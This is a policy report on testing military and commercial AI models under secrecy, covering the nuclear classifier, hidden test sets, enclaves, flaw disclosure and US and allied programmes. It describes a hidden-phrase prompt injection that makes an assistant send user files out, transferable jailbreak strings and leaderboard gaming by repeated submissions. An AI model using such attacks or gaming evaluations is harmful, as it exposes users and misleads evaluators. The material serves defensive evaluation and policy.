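The fullest public account of testing a model across a classification barrier comes from Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. They wanted to know whether a commercial chatbot would help someone build a nuclear weapon. The agency couldn't tell the company everything that makes an answer dangerous, and the company couldn't show the agency its customers' conversations. The test was for misuse of a commercial model, so it isn't evidence about whether a drone can find its target, but a drone's red team and developer would face similar limits on what they could share.

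In April 2024, NNSA staff began adversarial testing of Claude 3 Sonnet in a Top Secret environment, and they later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet there too. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in such an environment before. The company did not disclose the findings.

After a year of this, the NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from an ordinary one about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could receive. They used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

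To test the classifier, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, some harmful and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts their number at more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, whose staff checked that the scores matched the intended labels. The company refined the classifier in response, and they repeated the process.

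The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. Anthropic didn't publish the mix of prompts, but these figures imply it. If *h* is the harmful share, then

0.948*h* + (1 − *h*) = 0.962

so *h* is 0.038/0.052, or about 73 per cent. For 300 prompts, the results would have looked roughly like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
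|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 208 | 11 | 219 |
| Benign | 0 | 81 | 81 |

The sample of 81 benign prompts is small. If the classifier's true false-positive rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in the sample is (1 − *q*)⁸¹, which stays above 5 per cent until *q* reaches about 3.6 per cent. So at 95 per cent confidence, the classifier could still wrongly flag nearly 4 in every 100 benign conversations. The detection rate is also uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 91 to 97 per cent.

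Harmful conversations also make up a far smaller share of real traffic than of the test. If 100 of every million conversations about nuclear subjects were harmful, the classifier would catch about 95 of them, but at a false-positive rate of 3.6 per cent it would also flag about 36,000 harmless ones. Even a rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about 1,000 false alarms, or ten for every harmful conversation.

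The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of its real traffic. Events in the Middle East had prompted people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second step, in which software reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussions of the news. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for real traffic, so outsiders can't compare these errors with the 3.6 per cent. The errors do suggest that the synthetic prompts lacked ambiguous cases. Anthropic says that its test data consisted of clear examples and that real conversations often fall into grey areas.

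The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who didn't know it was running. That is a useful check, but their prompts were deliberately alarming and so fairly easy to catch. The test figures may also somewhat overstate the classifier's performance, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it tested the final version on fresh prompts or on ones already used to refine it.

A more basic limit is that the sanitised list may omit a question that is dangerous for a reason found only in a Top Secret file. Neither the classifier nor the synthetic prompts will then cover it. The NNSA could look for such gaps by running the classifier on secret prompts inside its own facility and telling the company only how many the classifier missed. Anthropic doesn't mention such a test in its account.

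Still, more than one company can use a list kept at a shareable level. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. The agency would then have to be comfortable with a leak from any of them.

### Synthetic pictures

A drone programme could copy these steps. The red team would list the conditions that cause failures, such as a parked truck, a patterned cover and a low sun, and the developer would generate artificial pictures of those conditions. Checking the pictures would be harder than checking prompts, because a nuclear expert can read a question and judge whether it is dangerous, but nobody can tell by eye whether a rendered truck fools a detector for the same reason as a real one.

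The red team can check whether a repair made with artificial pictures also works on the secret frames by testing the repaired detector on both. Suppose the repair raises detection of covered trucks from 36 to 80 per cent on the artificial pictures, but only from 36 to 50 per cent on the secret frames. About a third of the improvement has carried over, and the detector has mostly learned to recognise the developer's artificial trucks. If officials agree to release the two results, the engineers will know that their pictures need improving without seeing the secret frames.

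Synthetic images become less safe to share as they become more realistic. An image generator trained on secret frames may reproduce some of them. Even a renderer written from scratch must match the real camera's resolution and noise to imitate it properly, so a very good substitute can become nearly as sensitive as the original footage.

### The AI Model Arena

The government can also ask developers to send in their models. It then runs every model on a hidden test set of pictures or questions that developers have never seen, and returns only the scores. Developers can't train on the answers because the government keeps the test data, and officials can compare many companies on equal terms.

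Britain has built a platform for comparing models in roughly this way. The Defence AI Centre, part of the Ministry of Defence, announced the AI Model Arena in November 2025. It developed the Arena with a government investment fund and Advai, the company behind the printable patterns. According to the ministry's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, the platform can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security, and gives suppliers feedback so they can improve their models. The Arena grew out of work in which the Royal Navy and Advai tested several suppliers' models side by side.

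Fawcett (2025) describes the process for Advai in *The AI Model Arena*. Suppliers submit trained models through a common interface, every model goes through the same tests, and the results appear on live leaderboards in a secure dashboard. Reliability means consistent behaviour in normal conditions, robustness at the edges of those conditions, and security under attack. Fawcett claims that the Arena can evaluate up to 20 times as many models as a traditional pilot, in half the time and for less money. Advai has an interest in saying so, though automated tests should be quicker than expert reviews of one system at a time.

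The Arena went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. The law firm expects it to expose some weaknesses early, but points out that no test before deployment can show what will happen once contractors connect a model to other systems. The ministry treats the Arena as a first filter before fuller testing.

Some of the test data may be public. The ministry may use open-source data or its own, according to DSEI Gateway's *UK to launch AI Model Arena to support suppliers* (2025). A high score on public pictures means little if the supplier has already trained on them.

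A September 2026 competition for computer vision on autonomous drones that swarm over land shows how the UK Ministry of Defence can release better data in stages. The notice, *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, gave suppliers from 16 September to 11 October to show how their models performed on a military object-detection task. Those who progressed were to spend the second half of October working closely with military users on "increasingly representative data", and a final stage was due in early 2027. Fewer companies see the better data, and by then the ministry has some evidence that they can use it. The notice doesn't give the classification of the data at any stage.

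### How scores give away a hidden test set

Feedback helps honest suppliers, but every score reveals a little about the test set, and a supplier can exploit this without meaning to. Suppose the set has 1,000 pictures, and a supplier submits 100 versions of a detector, each with a true accuracy of 80 per cent. Luck typically moves each score by about 1.3 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best version will score about 83 per cent, and the ministry will see a three-point improvement that will not appear in the field. The real effect would be smaller, because versions of one detector share many mistakes.

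A deliberate attack can go much further. Suppose a simpler test requires a model only to say whether each picture contains a military vehicle. The supplier writes programs that ignore what the picture shows and convert its pixel values into an arbitrary yes or no. These programs score 50 per cent on average, but one might happen to score 51.5 and another 48.8. The supplier keeps the first and reverses the answers of the second, which raises its score to 51.2.

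After 500 submissions, the supplier combines all the programs by majority vote. Each program classifies only about 51.3 per cent of the test set correctly, but together they classify about 71 per cent correctly. The supplier has never seen a test picture, and the combined program can't recognise a vehicle, so it would do no better than a coin toss on new pictures. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described attacks of this kind on machine-learning competitions in 2015.

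A defence ministry may worry more that scores will reveal what is in the test pictures. A supplier, or a spy working for one, could submit its normal detector and then a version built to fail on any picture containing snow. If the score drops from 80 to 68 per cent, at least 12 per cent of the pictures contain snow, which is a clue to where the ministry expects to fight. Detailed feedback makes this easier. If a report lists detection rates by vehicle, weather and time of day, its headings reveal the ministry's categories.

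Stealing the pictures this way would be impractically slow. A test of 1,000 pictures has 1,001 possible scores, so each score reveals at most about 10 bits of information. An uncompressed colour picture 640 pixels square contains nearly 10 million bits, so extracting it would take about a million submissions.

Organisers can limit the number of submissions or round the scores. Rounding to the nearest five points would turn most of the arbitrary programs' scores into 50, but about one in nine would still be 45 or 55 and give the supplier usable information. Blum and Hardt proposed reporting a new score only if it clearly beats the supplier's previous best. Organisers would be safer still giving feedback from one set of pictures and making the final choice with a set they have never used.

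Limiting each supplier's submissions may not be enough in a large competition. If 100 suppliers each make five submissions, the organisers return 500 sets of results, and several suppliers might secretly share an owner. The notice for the September competition gives no limit on submissions.

### Enclaves and encrypted tests

A hidden test set protects the ministry's pictures, but suppliers still have to trust the ministry and Advai with their models. A secure hardware enclave, which is a protected area of a processor, is meant to protect both sides. It keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read them. The processor can also sign a statement identifying exactly which program it is running, which is called attestation.

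For the drone, the developer and the ministry would first agree on an evaluation program and inspect its code. The developer would send its encrypted weights, and the ministry would send its encrypted frames. Each would check the attestation before releasing its key. The program would then run the detector, report the detection rate and erase everything else. It could also use the weights to search for adversarial patterns and report only how well the best one worked, which would give the ministry a white-box result without giving it the weights.

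OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a small demonstration of this method with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, using the old language model GPT-2 in place of a secret one. The steps worked together, but a frontier model spread over many processors would be much harder to test this way.

Enclaves are also vulnerable to physical attack. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses less than $1,000 of equipment to watch the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted keys from recent Intel and AMD enclaves and could forge attestations. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against someone with physical access to the machine, which matters a good deal if the developer's weights are on a machine in a ministry's own building. Using an enclave also doesn't make a commercial data centre approved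 for Secret data.

Cryptographic methods rely on mathematics instead of a chip maker, but they take much more computing. In secure multi-party computation, several computers process secret data that none of them can see in full. For example, a pixel value of 200 can be split into two shares, 917 and 283, which go to different computers. The shares add up to 1,200, which becomes 200 because the count returns to zero at 1,000. Either share alone looks random. The computers can add secret values by adding their own shares, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, and a detector constantly multiplies weights by pixels. Homomorphic encryption avoids these messages by letting one computer do arithmetic directly on encrypted numbers, but it usually takes far more calculation.

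In 2023 researchers reported that PUMA, a multi-party computation system, took about five minutes to produce one token from a language model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, 10,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take 19 years. A drone's detector has far fewer weights, but it uses each one at many positions in an image, so processing one frame can take nearly as much arithmetic as generating one token. If the time were similar, 1,000 frames would take three or four days. That is acceptable for a final check, but too slow for a red team trying 100,000 patterns. Researchers have since found faster methods, and DARPA has funded chips designed for homomorphic encryption since 2021.

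A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a particular set of weights produced a particular result without revealing the weights. The ministry could later check that the drone carries the model that passed the test. But whoever produces the proof normally has to hold the test pictures, so the method protects the developer's secrets and not the ministry's. The 2024 paper "zkLLM: Zero Knowledge Proofs for Large Language Models" reports that its system could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes.

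These techniques ensure that only the agreed output is released, but even a score can leak information. The two sides still have to decide how much the output may reveal and how often to repeat the test. An engineer who receives only a detection rate from an enclave also has little idea what to fix.

### Combining the methods

The NNSA attacked the model in a Top Secret environment, sent out a sanitised list and then checked the repair with synthetic prompts. A drone programme could do something similar and finish with a hidden test on the secret frames. The engineers would have to wait for each answer and work without the frames, so the repair would probably take longer than with cleared staff.

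| Method | What moves | Who sees the secrets | What a good result proves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in a government environment | Weights, to the government | Cleared testers; the platform's operator may be able to reach the weights | That this version works on the real data | The copy goes out of date, and the developer doesn't learn why it failed |
| Cleared company staff | A few engineers, to the data | Those engineers | That someone who knows the model understands the failure | They can't explain it to colleagues, or give it away in trying |
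| Training in a classified facility | A copy of the model, to the data | Cleared operators, and rarely company staff | That the repair works on the real data | The weights may memorise secrets, and each new version needs training again |
| Hidden test set | Models in, scores out | The organisers | That the model does well on pictures its developer hasn't seen | Repeated scores reveal the set, and suppliers fit their models to it |
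| Surrogate or synthetic data | Artificial examples, to the developer | Nobody outside, if the data is truly artificial | That the model handles the artificial cases | Real cases differ, or the data is realistic enough to be sensitive |
| Sanitised findings | A list or description, to the developer | Only the officials who write it | Nothing until someone tests the repair | The detail that matters is missing |
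| Hardware enclave | Encrypted weights and data in, an agreed result out | Neither side, if the chip is sound | That the agreed program produced the result | Someone with physical access extracts the keys |
| Cryptographic evaluation | Encrypted or divided data, or a proof | Neither side with encrypted computation; the developer sees the test data with an ordinary zero-knowledge proof | With a proof, that the stated weights produced the result | It is too slow for large models or long searches |

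## Who is told about the flaws a test finds

When a red team finds faults in a model, officials have to decide whom to tell. The developer needs to know in order to fix them. Other users of the same model may also need to know, but if the model is on general sale, they could include the enemy as well as allied armies and hospitals.

### From discovery to repair

The red team first has to confirm the fault. In the invented drone test, the detector found only 18 of 50 trucks under the printed sheet. A second crew should repeat the passes with a different truck and drone, in case a dirty lens or a poor video link caused some of the misses. Tests of language models need more repeats because the same prompt can produce different answers. If a hidden instruction works 3 times in 100, a team that tries it 20 times has a 54 per cent chance of never seeing it work.

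When a test finds a flaw, officials classify the finding and decide whether the developer may receive it. A useful report gives the model version, the input, the settings, the number of attempts and successes, and the effect on the mission. If it leaves out the version, the developer's engineers may test a newer model, find nothing wrong and close the case.

When the developer returns the repaired model, the red team repeats the original attack and tries variations, in case the detector has learned to recognise only the third sheet. The team should also rerun its older tests, because retraining can bring back faults that the developer had already fixed.

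Other drone crews need a warning before they receive the new weights, but telling them not to trust the detector before ten in the morning would reveal the secret part of the finding. The officer writing the warning could instead tell crews to check every covered vehicle by eye at all hours, which means more work for them but protects the source.

Zorz (2026) reports in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* that Polish officials recently went through most of these steps with ordinary software. CERT Polska, a Polish computer security team, used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. Its researchers checked the findings on real systems, MikroTik released fixes, and the team confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had seen. Testers of an AI model would have more reason to worry that other attacks still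 worked.

### One weapon or a million users

The drone's detector belongs to a single programme, and no civilian depends on it. The government controls every copy and can eventually repair them all. Once the developer and the crews know about the printed sheet, telling anyone else would bring little benefit.

A commercial language model is different because organisations outside the military use it too. Suppose a red team finds that a certain phrase, hidden in a document, makes a popular assistant send the user's files to an outside address. An enemy could use the phrase against a headquarters, a criminal against a hospital, and an intelligence agency against a foreign ministry that uses the same assistant. Fixing the flaw would protect the headquarters and the hospital, but the agency could no longer use it to get the ministry's files.

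Officials may want to repair the military version first, because classified copies tend to lag behind the public service. If the public service were repaired first, an attacker could compare it before and after the update, work out what had changed and try the same attack on the classified copy. But repairing the military version first leaves civilian users such as hospitals exposed for longer.

The same flaw can also affect models from different companies. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used small open models to calculate odd-looking strings of text that made a model answer harmful requests. At least one string worked for 86.6 per cent of the requests they put to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 46.9 per cent of those to GPT-4, but for only 2.1 per cent with Anthropic's Claude 2. A red team that finds such a string for one product can't assume that it will or won't work on rival products. Longpre and colleagues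 proposed in 2025 that people who find AI flaws should send a standard report to a coordination centre, which would pass it on to every affected developer. If the flaw were classified, the centre and each of those developers would need staff with security clearance.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to repair because the developer can publish a better version but can't update the copies people already have. Disclosing a flaw helps users who replace their copies but also gives attackers a method to use against everyone else.

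### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government has made similar choices about software for years. In November 2017 the first Trump administration published the charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which agencies decide whether to report a software flaw or keep it secret for use in spying, law enforcement or military operations. "Equities" here means the competing interests of different agencies. The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* puts the public's interest in cybersecurity first and favours disclosing flaws to protect it.

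The process starts when an agency learns of a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known, as the law-firm note *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws* explains. The agency sends a description to a secretariat run by the National Security Agency (NSA), according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*. The NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, both protects government networks and breaks into foreign ones. Other agencies have five working days to say whether the flaw matters to them. If they disagree about what to do, a board drawn from ten departments and agencies decides, by vote if necessary. The government tries to tell the vendor within seven working days of a decision to disclose, and each year it reviews any decision to withhold.

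The board can also choose something in between. It can tell users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, limit how the government uses the flaw, inform allies at a classified level or inform the vendor indirectly. These options would suit AI flaws quite well. For example, officials could tell every user of the vulnerable assistant to block it from sending files outside the organisation, without revealing the phrase.

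Other parts of the process fit AI less well:

| What officials need to establish | Ordinary software flaw | AI flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Is it new and not publicly known? | A particular bug usually is or isn't | The method may have been public for years, while the input that beats this model is new |
| Is it a vulnerability at all? | Usually clear from the code | A prompt that defeats safeguards uses the ordinary text box, and the charter leaves out misuse of a product's available features |
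| Can the vendor repair it? | Normally, by changing some code | The developer may need to retrain, and may have no reliable fix |
| Who else has it? | Users of the same code | Perhaps users of rival models too |
| How long will the decision last? | Until the annual review | The developer may replace the model before then |

The number of flaws to review is another problem. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had considered in earlier years, but didn't report how many the government withheld. An automated red team could produce 10,000 working prompts in a week, so a board would have to judge related prompts in groups and decide how similar two prompts must be to count as one flaw.

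Software flaws are also becoming more numerous. In *After the Flood*, Michael Daniel (2026) argues that the process must change to handle the many flaws AI will find. He knows the earlier version of the process well from his time as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator.

The 2017 charter has no separate rules for AI models. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, which is broad enough to include the printed sheet. But a programme office that finds a fault in its own drone would normally treat it as a repair job and might not think to send it to the secretariat.

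### Prompt disclosure and withholding

Supporters of prompt disclosure argue that someone else will find the flaw anyway. If *r* is the chance of that in any one year, the chance over *t* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*

Estimates of *r*, the annual rate of rediscovery, vary. In 2017, RAND researchers estimated from about 200 software flaws that outsiders find and publish 5.7 per cent of a secret stockpile each year. The same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris used mostly public bug reports and put the rate of independent rediscovery at 15 to 20 per cent a year. Over three years, the chance that a flaw is rediscovered is 16 per cent at the RAND rate and 49 per cent at a rate of 20 per cent. If AI tools raised the rate to a hypothetical 60 per cent, the chance would be 94 per cent. A rise of this kind would greatly weaken the case for withholding flaws. It would matter less for the printed sheet,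 because few people can test patterns against a secret detector.

A flaw that a government keeps secret can also leak. In 2017 thieves published hacking tools that the NSA had built, and other attackers used one of them to spread WannaCry, a program that disrupted British hospitals. When the charter appeared that November, The Washington Times (2017) reported growing concern about the government's hoarding of such tools. Microsoft had released a fix two months before WannaCry, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Earlier disclosure would have given them more time, though some would probably still not have installed the fix before the attack.

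Officials who favour withholding flaws point to what the government gives up by disclosing them. An official quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) said the government had lost "some really exquisite capabilities" through past disclosures. A flaw in an opponent's AI could be just as valuable, for example if it kept a missile battery from recognising an aircraft. If a commercial model had the same flaw, telling the vendor might lead to it being fixed in both systems.

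Withholding is also easier to defend when no repair exists. Zou and colleagues warned the companies before publishing. The companies could block those particular strings, but the researchers could calculate new ones. If a developer can do no more than that, a detailed report increases the number of people who know the attack without making the model much safer. But a developer that knows about the flaw can still warn customers not to connect the model to sensitive tools.

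A reasonable rule for commercial models would be to tell the developer about flaws by default. Any agency that objects would have to name the operation it wants to protect and accept a deadline much shorter than a year. The case for telling the developer is even stronger when the flaw is in the military's own weapon, because the attack can rarely be used against an opponent and the government's own troops depend on the repair. The developer may still have to work from a sanitised report.

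### Executive Order 14409 and the voluntary programme

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order set up classified benchmarks for AI models' hacking abilities. Under it, the NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

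Besides giving the government early access, developers can ask whether a model qualifies and help choose the trusted partners that will see it next. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the model is released to those partners, so the public may have to wait longer. The order forbids officials to read it as authority to require licensing or approval of new models.

These benchmarks measure how much a model could help a hacker. They don't measure a defence red team's main concern, which is how easily an enemy could fool the model. A model could score too low to qualify and still follow every hidden instruction in an intercepted message.

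Under the order, officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office takes this to mean that the NSA's director decides when sharing is appropriate, though the wording could also mean that the director decides only which models qualify. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote that companies can decline the program but not the designation. He objects that a company can't see or contest the test that leads to its designation.

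Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train on them and foreign hackers could learn from them. It is harder to see why a company shouldn't know its own score. If the score would reveal too much, the NSA could show it to a few of the company's employees who have security clearances.

Little of the rest is public either. The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself isn't, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would see the details. It was also unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. CBS News' *White House framework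 for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials and companies were also working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc".

Safety advocates criticised the secrecy. A columnist at Semafor agreed that nobody tests medicines or cars by secret methods, but suggested that the government doesn't yet have much to hide, because the field is as young as aviation was in the 1920s. If he is right, publishing the framework would do little harm and would let outside researchers improve it.

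The programme leaves out open-weight models. The White House told developers this in August, the same day the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, promoted American open-source AI at a conference, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The government can download these models after release like anyone else. But testing before release would be more useful for them than for any other models, because the developer can't fix every copy once they are released.

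### What the companies and the NSA tell each other

Before the order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, was the main government tester of commercial models. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to tests before release, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported.

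CAISI had also published some findings, including security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House on 26 June about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. He asked the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible. A company that had never signed an agreement with CAISI could learn from a published report about a rival's model, but not from a private briefing to that rival.

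The NSA now has a larger role. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Access could mean using a company's ordinary service, running a copy on government computers or receiving a model for security testing. Kosiba didn't say which companies were involved or whether any had provided an unreleased model. Defense One also cites a New York Times report that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to test the defences of American military networks. The agency was also evaluating how well Mythos finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

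The NSA is therefore a tester, a customer and potentially an attacker, as well as the secretariat of the process for disclosing flaws. These roles don't show that it withholds flaws in AI models, but a developer has no obvious way to find out whether it does, and may hesitate to hand over weights without some promise that it will be told what the testers find.

Companies do report important discoveries to the government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it, but VandeHei couldn't establish whether they all paused. The discoveries were weaknesses that AI had helped find in other people's systems, not faults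 in the models. The companies kept them secret for months before OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December that each had found some.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several. The order gives no power to do this, so the companies presumably agreed, although a company that sells to the government may find such a request hard to refuse. In *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, Barrett (2026) reports that the NSA denied slowing AI. In *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, DiMolfetta (2026) noted the same day that the agency didn't say whether it had asked for a pause.

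The public record contains several examples of companies giving the government models or discoveries, but much less about what the government shares in return. One good example of such sharing is the nuclear classifier, for which officials gave Anthropic a sanitised list of warning signs. It is not publicly known how often the NSA tells a developer about a flaw, how much detail it gives or whether it warns competitors with the same flaw.

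The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched in July as Gold Eagle. It collects findings from government and industry and coordinates repairs, but doesn't order companies to make repairs. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that officials hadn't said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. The order defines the clearinghouse's task as handling software vulnerabilities and patches, which may leave out a flaw that exists only in a model's weights.

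### Duties to assess and report

The fiscal 2026 defence act already imposes some duties. Section 1512 requires the department-wide AI security policy, which covers leakage and prompt injection. It also requires a review of current practice by 31 August 2026. Section 1533 requires a team from across the department to develop a common framework for assessing AI models, and officials must then apply it to the major models. Contractors' own security is covered separately, in section 1513.

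| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 | Sets a Pentagon policy on AI security and a review of current practice | Law since 18 December 2025; the deadline for the review has passed |
| Section 1533 | Creates a team and a common framework for assessing AI models | Law since 18 December 2025; team due by June 2026, framework by June 2027, assessments by January 2028 |
| House proposal | Creates a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities | A proposal, which creates no duties unless Congress enacts it |
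| Senate bill | Makes large AI contractors report incidents and flaws to the Pentagon | Before the Senate in October 2026 |
| White House commitment | Six companies promise independent audits and internal controls | Voluntary; announced in September 2026 |

The Pentagon can meet the August deadline by sending a report to congressional committees, without publishing anything. A framework for assessing models doesn't by itself give a developer the right to hear the results.

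An earlier House bill, from 2024, would have had NIST include AI flaws in its public database of vulnerabilities and study voluntary incident reporting, but it expired at the end of that Congress. A public database would work well for a jailbreak in a commercial chatbot, but it couldn't list the printed sheet, except perhaps as a general warning about patterned covers.

The Senate bill is more specific. In *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, Vincent (2026) reported on 8 October that Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed it as the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours. They would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days.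 Those seven days would start only when the company discovers that the problem is material, so it could spend two months deciding whether a flaw is material and still comply.

The bill would help the Pentagon learn about flaws that companies find. The reporting duties that Vincent describes all require companies to report to the Pentagon, so the bill wouldn't help a company learn about flaws that the Pentagon finds. The $100 million threshold would also exclude many small developers, probably including the one that built the invented drone's detector.

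The White House's agreement with industry is weaker because it is "morally binding", which means that nobody can sue to enforce it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the agreement, called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

### Allies

On 17 November OpenAI announced that it was giving NATO's core institutions access to its advanced cybersecurity models. *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* puts their use at up to 300 billion tokens a month. NATO gets access through Daybreak, a programme for vetted defenders that also serves national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. OpenAI says it has also offered Ukraine access since September, for defending civilian infrastructure.

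European agencies have already used such tools to find real flaws in software. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which protects EU institutions, used several companies' models to review 27 software projects. According to Zorz, the projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible problems and confirmed 95 per cent of them, about 84.

Under this arrangement, allies get a tool for finding flaws in software but may not learn about flaws in the tool itself. If an American red team found that a hidden instruction could make one of these models overlook a break-in, NATO's defenders would want to know at once. But if officials marked the finding NOFORN, they could tell OpenAI but not NATO. OpenAI could then repair the model for everyone without explaining why. The repair would protect NATO from further attacks of this kind, but its staff wouldn't know to search their records for earlier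 ones.

Findings can also be held up in the other direction, because NATO's rules would require the originator's consent before a classified finding could be given to an American company. Members could avoid some delay by agreeing in advance that a developer may always receive a sanitised description of a flaw in its own product.

AUKUS, the defence technology partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, has a more direct need for such an agreement. In a British trial in April 2023, the three countries retrained AI models in flight and exchanged them. An ally that receives a model also receives its weaknesses, so it should get the test results too. The exemption from American export licences makes sharing them easier for approved organisations, but each country still decides who may see its classified results.

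Companies and governments also share information informally. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that in April OpenAI briefed American agencies and members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the AUKUS countries, Canada and New Zealand. The NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to Mythos through Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Britain can therefore run its own tests and doesn't depend entirely on American ones. Smaller allies may have neither the staff nor the access to do the same.

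### Who can check a classified safety claim

If an official announces that a model has passed a classified test and is safe for military use, members of the relevant congressional committees can ask for the results, but few have technical staff who could judge them. Inspectors general can examine whether officials followed the rules. The Pentagon also has an independent office for operational testing, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth cut its staff by about half. The developer knows the model best, but wants to sell it and may not see the test.

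In 2018, GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, published its equities process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws. GCHQ starts from a presumption that it will disclose a flaw, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the process. A judge can check whether officials considered the right interests and kept proper records, but would need technical advisers to say whether 400 prompts were enough to test a language model.

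A second cleared red team could check the result more directly, especially if it worked for a different agency and hadn't seen the first team's report. If each team found 20 faults and 16 were the same, they have probably found most of the faults that such teams can find. If only two were the same, a simple estimate of the total is 20 × 20 / 2, or about 200. This estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every fault was equally easy to find. Since teams with similar training tend to find the same easy faults, the true number is likely to be higher.

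Officials could also publish some facts about a test without revealing any secrets, such as the version of the model, the testers' access level, the number of attempts and who did the scoring. If they announced that three testers had spent two days on an earlier version of the model with black-box access, Congress and the troops would know not to rely on the result, and an enemy would learn very little.
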